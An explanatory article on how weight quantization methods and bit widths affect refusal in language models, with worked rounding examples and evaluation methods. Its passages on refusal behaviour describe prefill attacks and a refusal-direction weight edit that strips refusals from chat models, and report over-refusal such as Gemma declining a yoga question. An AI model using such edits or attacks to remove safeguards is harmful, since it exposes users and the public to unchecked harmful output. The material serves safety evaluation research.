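# How bit width and quantization method affect refusal in language models

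## What is quantization, and what does it mean for a model to stay safe?

Quantization stores a language model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding each number to one of a small set of values. Developers usually release open models, whose files anybody can download, with 16 bits per number. At that precision, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 15 GiB. A 4-bit copy takes up less than 5 GiB, so it fits on a laptop, and it does most tasks nearly as well.

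Safety testing tends to happen before a model is quantized. A developer checks that the original 16-bit model refuses to help with a bomb or a fraud, then publishes it. Somebody else, often with a single command, makes the smaller files that people download. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people who run a chat model on their own phone or laptop mostly use a 4-bit version, while the safety evaluation covered the original. Kurt (2026) writes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that most deployments of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, rely on quantized files. Neither paper gives download counts, so both claims rest on knowledge of the field rather than a survey. Kadadekar (2026) observes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that people who do check a copy tend to check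 its quality first and its safety later, if at all.

The gap matters because quantized copies don't always behave like their originals. Kadadekar found copies whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 60 percentage points while the quality of their text held steady, and Kaya found one that complied with fewer harmful requests than its original did. The effect on refusal therefore depends largely on the particular build, meaning one quantized copy of one model, made with one method and one group of settings.

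### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training and stored in large matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as each token passes through its layers, so they change with the input. At each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these vectors so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

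A developer can round a model's weights, activations or KV cache, but the errors arise differently in each. Weights are the easiest case because the rounding happens once, in advance, and anyone can inspect the error. Activations are harder. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few tokens produce outlying values that stretch the range and crowd most other values into a few coarse intervals. The KV cache grows with the conversation, and *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) attributes the recent interest in compressing it to long contexts and large serving batches, where the cache, not the weights, becomes the memory bottleneck. Because the model reuses each cached vector at every later step, errors in the cache may also build up as the reply gets longer.

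Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 when both are 4-bit. Most copies that people run at home are weight-only builds. Qwen's guide *llama.cpp* explains that the file stores the weights in few bits and the program converts them back for computation. Kurt notes that some llama.cpp routines briefly round activations to 8 bits within a single operation, so the weight-only label is not exact. Nearly all of these builds are made by post-training quantization, in which the developer rounds a finished model without training it further.

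### Rounding a group of weights by hand

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. The program takes a group of neighbouring weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and lays an evenly spaced grid between them. With *b* bits it can number 2^b grid points, which leaves 2^b − 1 gaps. The documentation of MLX, Apple's software framework for running models on its own chips, gives the step between neighbouring points as

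step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1).

For each weight, the program subtracts the smallest value, divides by the step, rounds to a whole number and stores the result. To recover an approximate weight, it multiplies the stored number by the step and adds the smallest value back.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, a range of 0.6. At 4 bits there are 15 gaps and the step is 0.6/15 = 0.04. A weight of 0.17 lies 0.47 above the bottom of the range, and 0.47/0.04 is 11.75, which rounds to 12. The program stores 12, and the recovered weight is −0.30 + 12 × 0.04 = 0.18. The same procedure applied to four sample weights gives these recovered values:

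| | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 256 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Step | 0.0024 | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.200 |
| −0.230 becomes | −0.229 | −0.220 | −0.214 | −0.300 |
| −0.050 becomes | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.043 | −0.100 |
| 0.013 becomes | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| 0.170 becomes | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.100 |
| Typical error | 0.0007 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.058 |

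Quantizing to 8 bits barely changes the weights, but quantizing to 2 bits gives 0.013 and 0.170 the same value, even though the second is about thirteen times the first.

The last row comes from a standard approximation. If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid points, its rounding error is uniform between −step/2 and +step/2. The average error is then zero, and the variance is the average of the squared error over that interval, which works out at step²/12. The typical error in the table is the square root of this, or step/√12. Kurt derives from the formula the rule of thumb that one extra bit cuts the variance about fourfold. At the narrow end the penalty is somewhat steeper, because the number of gaps is 2^b − 1 and not 2^b: going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the variance by 4.6, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 5.4. (With only four grid points the assumption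 of a uniform error is itself rough.)

The range matters as much as the bit width. If a single weight of 0.90 joined the group, the range would double to 1.2 and the 4-bit step to 0.08, which would quadruple the error variance for every other weight in the group. Programs therefore quantize weights in small groups, so that an outlier increases the error for 63 other weights rather than for a whole matrix. Round-to-nearest also rounds each weight without regard to its role in the model, while methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide which errors matter most.

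### Why "4-bit" is not 4 bits per weight

The program stores each group's step (the scale) and smallest value (the offset) so that it can undo the rounding. If each takes 16 bits, a group of 64 weights carries 32 extra bits, or half a bit per weight, so a nominal 4-bit build actually uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the overhead doubles and the build uses 5 bits per weight. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights and no offset, uses 4.25 bits per weight.

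Many files also mix bit widths, keeping some layers at higher precision than others. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists the result for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The digit after the Q in each name is the nominal bit width, and the final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large.

| File type | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (unquantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
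| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.30 | 4.02 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

A "3-bit" Q3_K_L file uses slightly more bits per weight than the "4-bit" MXFP4 format, and the "2-bit" Q2_K uses more than 3. The size can also vary between models under the same label. Q4_K_M uses 4.89 bits per weight in this 8B model and about 5.00 in the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that Kaya studied. Two methods compared "at 4 bits" may therefore use different amounts of storage, and part of any difference in behaviour may come from the finer grid rather than from a better method.

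### How refusal arises

A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version gave no harmful answers. The difference comes from safety training, which usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, the developer rewards replies that people or a scoring model prefer, using either reinforcement learning or a more direct method that works from pairs of better and worse replies.

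Safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the first few words of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues also tested the base models with prefill, which fixes the first words of the reply. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. A model without safety training will continue a refusal once one has begun, because text that starts that way normally continues that way. The next-token probabilities of the chat and base models along a harmful answer also differed most in the first few tokens.

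The weakness appears when a response opens with harmful text instead of a refusal. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Training rarely covers this case because human writers don't produce examples that begin to explain a crime and then break off. A model that always opens with a refusal is also never penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

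These measurements cover models from 2023 and 2024, and different training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. A model whose refusal is shallow can also still represent the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harmfulness in the activations grows clearer deeper into a harmful reply, although reading it requires inserting special tokens.

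Inside the network, refusal also depends largely on a single direction in the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set just after the instruction ended, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a vector for each layer and token position. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts, and its direction is called the refusal direction. When they removed the component along this direction from every activation, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds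 that yoga could be dangerous.

The same removal works as a permanent edit to the weights, with little effect on the model's other abilities. On one standard test, the edit raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B answered from 7.0% to 79.2%. A small change to the weights can therefore remove refusal and leave the rest of the model nearly intact, which is the main theoretical reason to worry about quantization. Rounding error may be less likely to have this effect because it isn't targeted at refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' edit was, and a random change in a space of several thousand dimensions has almost no component along any one direction. Experiments are needed to show whether quantization weakens refusal in practice.

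Describing refusal as "a single direction" is also somewhat simplified. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work in which families of directions can control refusal and a separate direction tracks whether the request is harmful. A jailbreak may therefore suppress the refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones.

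### How researchers measure refusal

Studies in this area commonly report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of jailbreak prompts written to get around a refusal, that receive a harmful answer. (Qi and colleagues use this term only when there is an attack, and otherwise call it the "harmfulness rate".) The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The first two rates are misleading without it, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on both.

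The refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100%, because a badly damaged build may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by using a second model to label the content safe or unsafe. A rule, model or person that labels replies is called a judge.

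Five prompt sets supply much of the evidence:

- AdvBench contains bluntly worded harmful instructions, and Kadadekar measures refusal on it.
- HarmBench pairs harmful requests with its own classifier for scoring attacks; Arditi and colleagues used the 159 "standard behaviors" in its test set.
- SORRY-Bench is a systematic test of refusal across many kinds of unsafe request.
- XSTest measures over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts that an overcautious model may decline.
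- WildJailbreak wraps harmful requests in tactics that real users have tried, and also includes harmless requests in the same style.

The choice of prompt set limits what a study can detect. Chat models refuse nearly all blunt requests like those in AdvBench, so if a model's refusal rate starts close to 100%, it can fall after quantization but can barely rise. In Kaya's tests on WildJailbreak, the unquantized Llama-3.2-3B already complied with 45% of the harmful prompts, so its refusal rate could move in either direction.

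## How do GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and GGUF k-quants round the weights?

Round-to-nearest works well at 8 bits but breaks down as the grid gets coarser. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) tested it on OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood that a model assigns to a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The original model scored 8.34. Round-to-nearest raised this to 10.54 at 4 bits and to about 7,300 at 3 bits, which makes the model useless. Their own method, GPTQ, raised it only to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

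Plain rounding sends each weight to the nearest grid point. To improve on this, GPTQ sends some weights to other points on the same grid, while AWQ, NF4 and the k-quants move the grid points. The methods also differ in whether they need calibration data, which is sample text used to find the errors that do the most damage. NF4 doesn't need it, but according to *LQ-LoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning quantized models, most recent methods use it because plain rounding has proved difficult at 4 bits and below.

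### GPTQ: later weights absorb earlier errors

A linear layer multiplies a matrix of weights W by its inputs X. GPTQ works on one layer at a time and looks for rounded weights W' that make

||WX − W'X||²

as small as possible. This is the squared difference between the original layer's output and the rounded layer's output, summed over all outputs and all tokens of the calibration text. The formula doesn't penalize changes to the weights as such. A weight whose input is always close to zero can have a large rounding error at almost no cost, and the errors of two weights can cancel if their inputs rise and fall together. The procedure runs as follows.

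1. The program fixes a grid for each row of weights, as in round-to-nearest.
2. It runs the calibration text through the model, records the layer's inputs and computes H = 2XXᵀ. This matrix, the Hessian of the objective, has an entry for every pair of inputs, and the entry is large and positive if the two inputs tend to be large together with the same sign.
3. It rounds the first column of W, which holds every weight that multiplies the first input.
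4. It adjusts the columns that it hasn't yet rounded, to offset the error it has just made. If *q* is the column just rounded, the weight in a later column *j* changes by −(w_q − round(w_q)) × [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq, where H covers only column *q* and the columns after it.
5. It rounds the next column, with the adjusted values, and carries on to the end.

For example, suppose an output has two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, the grid points are multiples of 0.1, and the calibration text gives two pairs of inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then H has 10 on its diagonal and 8 elsewhere, and the ratio of inverse entries in step 4 is −0.8. The program rounds 0.34 to 0.3, an error of 0.04. It then adds 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the second weight, which becomes 0.262 and rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2.

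| | Weights | Outputs for the two samples | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0 |
| Round-to-nearest | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.0221 |
| GPTQ | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.0101 |

The second weight ends up further from its original value (0.07 away instead of 0.03), but the output error falls by more than half. GPTQ doesn't necessarily find the best combination. The pair 0.4 and 0.2 would give an error of only 0.0081, but GPTQ never tries it because it rounds the first weight to the nearest point and doesn't change it afterwards.

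The result depends on the calibration text. If the two pairs of inputs had been (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the inputs in each pair would have opposite signs and the correction would be −0.032. The second weight would become 0.198 and round to 0.2. So two GPTQ builds of the same model, with the same bit width and grid, can store different weights because their makers used different calibration text.

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of text from crawled websites. They chose generic text so that the calibration data would not be specific to the tasks they tested on. They also fed each block of layers the outputs of the blocks they had already quantized, so that later layers could partly compensate for earlier errors, and they report that this helped noticeably.

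The paper's main contribution is speed. An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, uses the same update but chooses the order of rounding separately for each row, always picking the weight that adds the least error next. This is too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding every row in the same fixed order is nearly as accurate. Because H depends only on the inputs, all rows can then share a single inverse, and GPTQ can quantize a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU.

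### AWQ: a finer grid for the weights with large inputs

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that the weights most worth protecting are those that multiply large activations. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Then they kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply one input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights, and choosing at random didn't help. A rounding error is multiplied by the input, so the same error does more harm where the input is large.

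Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix makes code awkward and slow. AWQ gets most of the benefit of keeping important weights at 16 bits without mixing the two. It multiplies the important channels by a factor *s* before rounding and divides the matching inputs by *s* when the model runs. These operations would cancel exactly if the weights weren't rounded, but when they are, the scaling reduces the rounding error.

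AWQ's formula sets the rounding step at the group's largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1), where b is the bit width. In a 4-bit group whose largest weight in absolute value is −0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. A weight of 0.233 rounds to 0.2, so with an input of 10 the output is 2 instead of 2.33, an error of 0.33. Doubling the weight to 0.466 and halving the input to 5 leaves the correct output unchanged, but the weight now rounds to 0.5, so the output is 2.5 and the error falls to 0.17.

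Doubling a weight before rounding doesn't always reduce its error. For example, 0.21 doubles to 0.42, rounds to 0.4 and is halved back to 0.2, the same result as without doubling. But doubling halves the error on average, because the weight can effectively take values 0.05 apart instead of 0.1 apart. In general, scaling by s multiplies the average error by 1/s, as long as the step stays the same.

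Scaling up a weight can also enlarge the step, which limits how far the scaling can go. If the important weight were 0.5, doubling it would give 1.0, which is larger than anything else in the group. The step would grow to 1.0/8 = 0.125, and every other weight in the group would be rounded to a coarser grid. Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by scaling the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B. A factor of 2 lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. A factor of 4 gave a slightly worse 12.36, because the step had changed in 21% of cases.

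AWQ therefore searches for the factor. For each channel it takes the average size of the activations on calibration text, s_X, and sets

s = s_X^α,

with one α for the whole layer. If α is 0.5, a channel with an average activation of 16 gets a factor of 4, and a channel with an average of 1 keeps a factor of 1. The program tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest difference between the original and the rounded layer's outputs. This is the same kind of error that GPTQ minimizes, though AWQ has only one number to adjust. A final step clips the extreme weights where a narrower range lowers the error. The division of the inputs usually disappears into the preceding operation, so it costs nothing when the model runs.

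AWQ uses much less information from the calibration text than GPTQ does. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, AWQ uses 4,096 averages to set the relative scales, while GPTQ uses a matrix with over eight million distinct entries. GPTQ should therefore depend more on the choice of text, and Lin and colleagues found that it does. They calibrated OPT-6.7B at 3 bits on either medical abstracts or Enron emails, then tested each version on both. Perplexity was higher when the calibration and test text differed than when they matched, by 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ and 2.3 to 4.9 for GPTQ. The test covered only one old model and was run by the people who invented AWQ, but the result is consistent with how the two methods use calibration text. It bears on safety because a model calibrated on web pages also meets a different kind of text when it receives a harmful request in chat format.

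In the same paper, GPTQ's results depend on the version used, so the name alone doesn't fully describe the method. On LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, plain rounding gave a perplexity of 7.01 and GPTQ gave 8.81, which is worse. A later version of GPTQ, which processes the columns in a different order, gave 6.53, and AWQ gave 6.35. Applying AWQ's scaling and then GPTQ's error correction gave OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 15.71 at 2 bits, where plain rounding failed completely.

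### NF4 and LLM.int8(): no calibration text

Many people who load a model through Hugging Face's Transformers library quantize it with bitsandbytes, which rounds the weights as it loads them. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, introduced its 4-bit format, NF4. The format is based on the idea that trained weights follow a roughly normal distribution, with many values near zero and few far from it. NF4 places its sixteen levels using the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that about equally many weights should round to each level. An evenly spaced grid would have as many levels at the sparse edges as in the crowded middle.

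The program takes a block of 64 weights, divides them by the largest absolute value in the block so that they lie between −1 and 1, and sends each to the nearest of these levels:

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The gaps between NF4's levels are about 0.08 to 0.09 next to zero and about 0.3 at the ends, compared with 0.133 everywhere for an even grid of sixteen points. NF4 has eight positive levels and seven negative ones because its designers wanted one of the sixteen levels to be exactly zero.

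In the round-to-nearest example, where the group runs from −0.30 to 0.30, NF4 rounds 0.170 to 0.169 and −0.050 to −0.055, both closer than the even 4-bit grid managed. It rounds −0.230 to −0.209, which is twice the even grid's error. NF4 is therefore more accurate for typical weights and less accurate for large ones. The paper's description of NF4 as "information theoretically optimal" refers to using every level equally often, which is not quite the same goal as making the average error small. In tests on several model families, Dettmers and colleagues found that NF4 did better than both 4-bit integers and an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format.

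NF4 also rounds its scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits by storing each scale in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 scales. A layer in NF4 then takes up about 4.13 bits per weight.

NF4 needs no calibration data because its levels come from a formula. Two people who quantize the same model with the same settings should therefore get the same weights, whereas with GPTQ or AWQ they would also need to use the same calibration data. But NF4 doesn't account for which channels carry large activations, and it treats every block alike.

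For 8 bits, bitsandbytes offers LLM.int8(), which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe in *LLM.int8()*. This method rounds both weights and activations, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights. A few activation dimensions with very large values make this difficult. In the paper's tests, models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions, but setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. LLM.int8() finds the input dimensions that contain a value above 6 and multiplies them in 16 bits. It multiplies the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits. On a 13-billion-parameter model, simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() left it at 12.45. The method checks for outliers in the user's input, so it needs no calibration text either.

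### GGUF k-quants: scales that share a scale

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp. Its simpler quantization types work much like round-to-nearest in small groups. Q8_0, for example, stores 32 weights at 8 bits each plus one 16-bit scale, or 8.5 bits per weight. The k-quants, whose names contain a K, store the scales more compactly so that they can use small groups at low bit widths.

GGUF k-quants group the weights at two levels. In Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight blocks of 32. Each block has its own scale and minimum, which the program stores as 6-bit multiples of a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum shared by the super-block. To recover a weight, the program multiplies its 4-bit number by the block's 6-bit scale and the super-block's scale, then subtracts the product of the block's 6-bit minimum and the super-block's minimum.

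Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a documentation page from an AI software company, lists the fields that determine the exact storage size. The weights take up 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits, the block scales and minimums 96 bits, and the two super-block values 32 bits. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 5 for ordinary groups of 32.

The other types vary this layout. Q6_K uses sixteen blocks of 16 weights with 8-bit scales and no minimum, for 6.56 bits per weight, according to Modular's *block_Q6_K*. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, a summary of the original design, lists 3.44 bits for Q3_K, 5.5 for Q5_K and 2.5625 for Q2_K. A comment in the source file *k quants* also gives 2.5625 for Q2_K, but the fields declared just below it include two 16-bit super-block values and add up to 2.625.

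The files people download need more than this because they mix types, and the final letter of the name indicates the mix. In Q4_K_M, llama.cpp uses Q6_K for about half of the matrices of two sensitive kinds, the attention layers' value matrices and the matrices that produce the feed-forward layers' output. It stores most of the remaining matrices in Q4_K. The larger the variant, the more matrices it stores at higher precision. Qwen's guide explains that a good mixture can lower the error considerably for a slight increase in size. The whole-file figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B and come from llama.cpp's documentation.

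| File type | Weights per scale | Bits per weight, main type alone | Bits per weight, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 32 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| Q6_K | 16 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Q5_K_M | 32 | 5.50 | 5.70 |
| Q4_K_M | 32 | 4.50 | 4.89 |
| Q3_K_S | 16 | 3.44 | 3.64 |
| Q2_K | 16 | 2.63 | 3.16 |

The gap is widest for Q2_K, where storage rises by a fifth because llama.cpp keeps some matrices in wider formats. The `--pure` option turns off this mixing to produce a uniform file, but few published files are made with it.

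In Kurt's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mix of bit widths affected both perplexity and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had a perplexity of 7.32 and solved 77.6% of the problems. Q3_K_S had a perplexity of 8.96 and solved 68.3%. Q3_K_L, which has the same nominal bit width but a different mix, had a perplexity of 7.81 and solved 74.1%. If a study reports only "3-bit GGUF", readers can't tell which of these variants it used.

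K-quants don't require calibration data, but they can use it. A companion program, *llama-imatrix*, runs a sample text through the model and records the average squared activation of each input channel. The result is the importance matrix. The quantizer then tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest weighted error,

Σ a_j (w_j − w'_j)²,

where a_j is the importance of channel *j*. These averages are in effect the diagonal of GPTQ's matrix XXᵀ. They record how large each input tends to be, but not which inputs are large together, so the quantizer can protect important weights and can't make one weight's error cancel another's.

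Two downloads labelled Q4_K_M may contain quite different weights. The label is the same whether or not the file was made with an importance matrix, which the documentation calls "highly recommended" but the standard command runs without. Kurt's builds appear to have been made with that plain command. The label also stays the same if someone applies AWQ's scaling before converting the model, as Qwen's guide suggests, or makes the file from an already quantized copy, which llama.cpp allows with a warning that quality may drop severely.

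### Codebooks at 2 bits, floating-point grids and training

One remedy for the coarse grid at 2 bits is to use smaller groups. Frantar and colleagues brought OPT-175B's perplexity down to 8.94 at about 2.6 bits per weight by using groups of 32. The alternative is vector quantization, which rounds several weights at once. It replaces, say, eight neighbouring weights with the closest entry in a codebook, a list of 65,536 possible sets of eight. An entry's number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. Eight separate 2-bit weights also have 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations, but those have to fill a regular box, including its corners, while codebook entries can be placed where sets of weights actually lie.

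AQLM and QuIP# are the best-known methods of this kind. AQLM learns codebooks for each layer from calibration data, minimizing the same output error as GPTQ, and can represent a set of weights as the sum of entries from several codebooks. QuIP# first multiplies the weight matrix by random orthogonal matrices, which spreads any outliers over many weights. It then uses a fixed codebook based on E8, the densest packing of points in eight dimensions. It also uses calibration data to adjust later weights for earlier rounding errors, much as GPTQ does. Both methods produce slower and more complicated builds than a k-quant, which is one reason they are less common on home computers.

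MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats that recent accelerator chips can multiply directly. Their codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, so the points lie closer together near zero, as in NF4. MXFP4 gives every 32 weights a shared scale that has to be a power of two. NVFP4 gives every 16 weights an 8-bit floating-point scale, which can also fall between powers of two, plus one scale for the whole matrix, and takes up 4.5 bits per weight. If the largest weight in a group is 0.30, NVFP4 can choose a scale of about 0.05, so that the code 6 stands for 0.30. The nearest power of two that still covers the range is 0.0625, so in MXFP4 the code 6 stands for 0.375 and all the gaps are about 25% wider than in NVFP4. A developer can convert weights to either format by plain rounding or with GPTQ, which works with almost any grid.

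Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights while the model is being trained. The program computes each output with rounded weights, then updates an unrounded copy of them. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, it would leave no useful gradient for the update, so the program usually treats the rounding step as if it passed values through unchanged. Lin and colleagues dismissed the approach in 2023 as too expensive for large language models, but some developers have since used it. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4 and released them in that format, so there is no ordinary 16-bit original to compare them with.

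### A general error, with no term for refusal

GPTQ, AWQ, AQLM and QuIP# all try to keep each layer's output close to the original's on average over some text. K-quants keep the weights themselves close to the originals, with or without importance weights, and NF4 rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen fixed levels. None of these formulas has a term for refusal or distinguishes refusals from other text. In their ethics statement, Frantar and colleagues noted that they had measured only accuracy and called for a thorough study of other effects, particularly bias.

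GPTQ minimises the total squared error in a layer's output, and a low total can still include a large error along the refusal direction. Lower total error should preserve more of every behaviour, including refusal, and a build whose layers all give the same outputs as the original will refuse whatever the original refuses. But suppose a layer's output has 4,096 dimensions and the squared error is spread evenly over them. The refusal direction then accounts for 1/4,096 of the total, so a hundredfold increase in the squared error along it would raise the total by only about 2.4%. A slightly larger reduction in the error along other directions would outweigh that increase, and GPTQ's objective would still improve.

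The usual calibration text makes this blind spot somewhat worse. The positions that matter most for refusal, at the end of the request and the start of the reply, are next to special tokens that rarely appear on ordinary web pages, so a GPTQ build calibrated on C4 has probably never been fitted to the activations there. Its maker could add harmful requests and their refusals to the sample without changing the algorithm. Those positions would then count in the average in proportion to their number and the size of their activations. Quantization-aware training gives the developer more control, because they choose the training objective as well as the examples and can reward refusals directly while the rounding is in place.

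## How is a change in refusal told apart from noise?

No common quantization method aims to preserve refusal, so researchers have to measure whether refusal has changed. They send the same prompts to the original model and a quantized version, label every reply, and compare the labels. However, the labels can be wrong, and they can change even when the model's safety hasn't.

### Keywords, judges and people

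The easiest way to label a reply is to search it for stock phrases such as "I can't". This keyword rule misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts a reply that apologizes and then helps as a refusal. On one Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's keyword rule and LLM judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Keyword rules also fail when a researcher prefills the start of the reply, because the prefill fills the place where a refusal phrase would normally appear.

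The rule's mistakes cancel in the comparison only if it makes the same ones on the original and the build, and quantization can change how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. In Kadadekar's audit, the builds that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and a keyword rule may miss some of these. The largest loss among GPTQ builds was 68 points on the audit's main measure, which appears to rely on keywords, and 51 points when scored by the judge. Both losses are large, but they differ by 17 points. In a separate study of batching, in which a server processes several requests together, Kadadekar (2026, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*) reviewed 63 apparent label changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as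 compliance.

An LLM judge reads the request and the reply and assigns a label, so it can recognize a refusal in any wording. But judges differ in what they count as a refusal. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label about 35,000 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, but the Llama judge labeled 87.0% as refusals and the Claude judge 80.4%, so switching judges would change the measured refusal rate by 6.6 points without any change in the model.

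Raw agreement also looks better than it is when most replies are refusals. Researchers therefore report Cohen's κ, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of replies. They would have agreed on about 71% by chance if each had assigned labels at random while using each label as often as it actually did. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

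Kadadekar reports a κ of 0.873 and raw agreement of 89.9% between two LLM judges. Both figures combine refusal with questions about truthfulness and bias, which have their own labels, so chance agreement is only about 20%. On the AdvBench refusal prompts alone, the judges agreed on 91.1% of labels. Two judges with similar refusal rates would agree on at least half of all yes-or-no labels by chance, so κ for those prompts can't be much above 0.82. It could be far lower, because if both judges counted 90% of the replies as refusals, chance agreement would be 82% and κ about 0.51. All ten builds that the audit had flagged stayed flagged with the other judge, but no human checked the labels.

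Human labels are the usual standard, although people disagree too. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five people with degrees in linguistics label 1,067 replies from each of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The labelers' agreement was 0.623 on Krippendorff's α, which is similar to κ but works for more than two people. An LLM judge matched the human labels 92% of the time.

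A judge can even label identical replies differently. Larsen found that the Claude judge gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given exactly the same reply five times. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for only 1 of 643 such prompts. The judge ran at its default temperature, which allows some randomness, and setting the temperature to zero should remove most of this noise.

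### How often labels change by themselves

A model normally chooses each token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature controls how much randomness there is, and the seed fixes the random choices. Most of this noise disappears at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token. Kaya regenerated 100 greedy replies from the same weights for two models, and all of them matched the originals.

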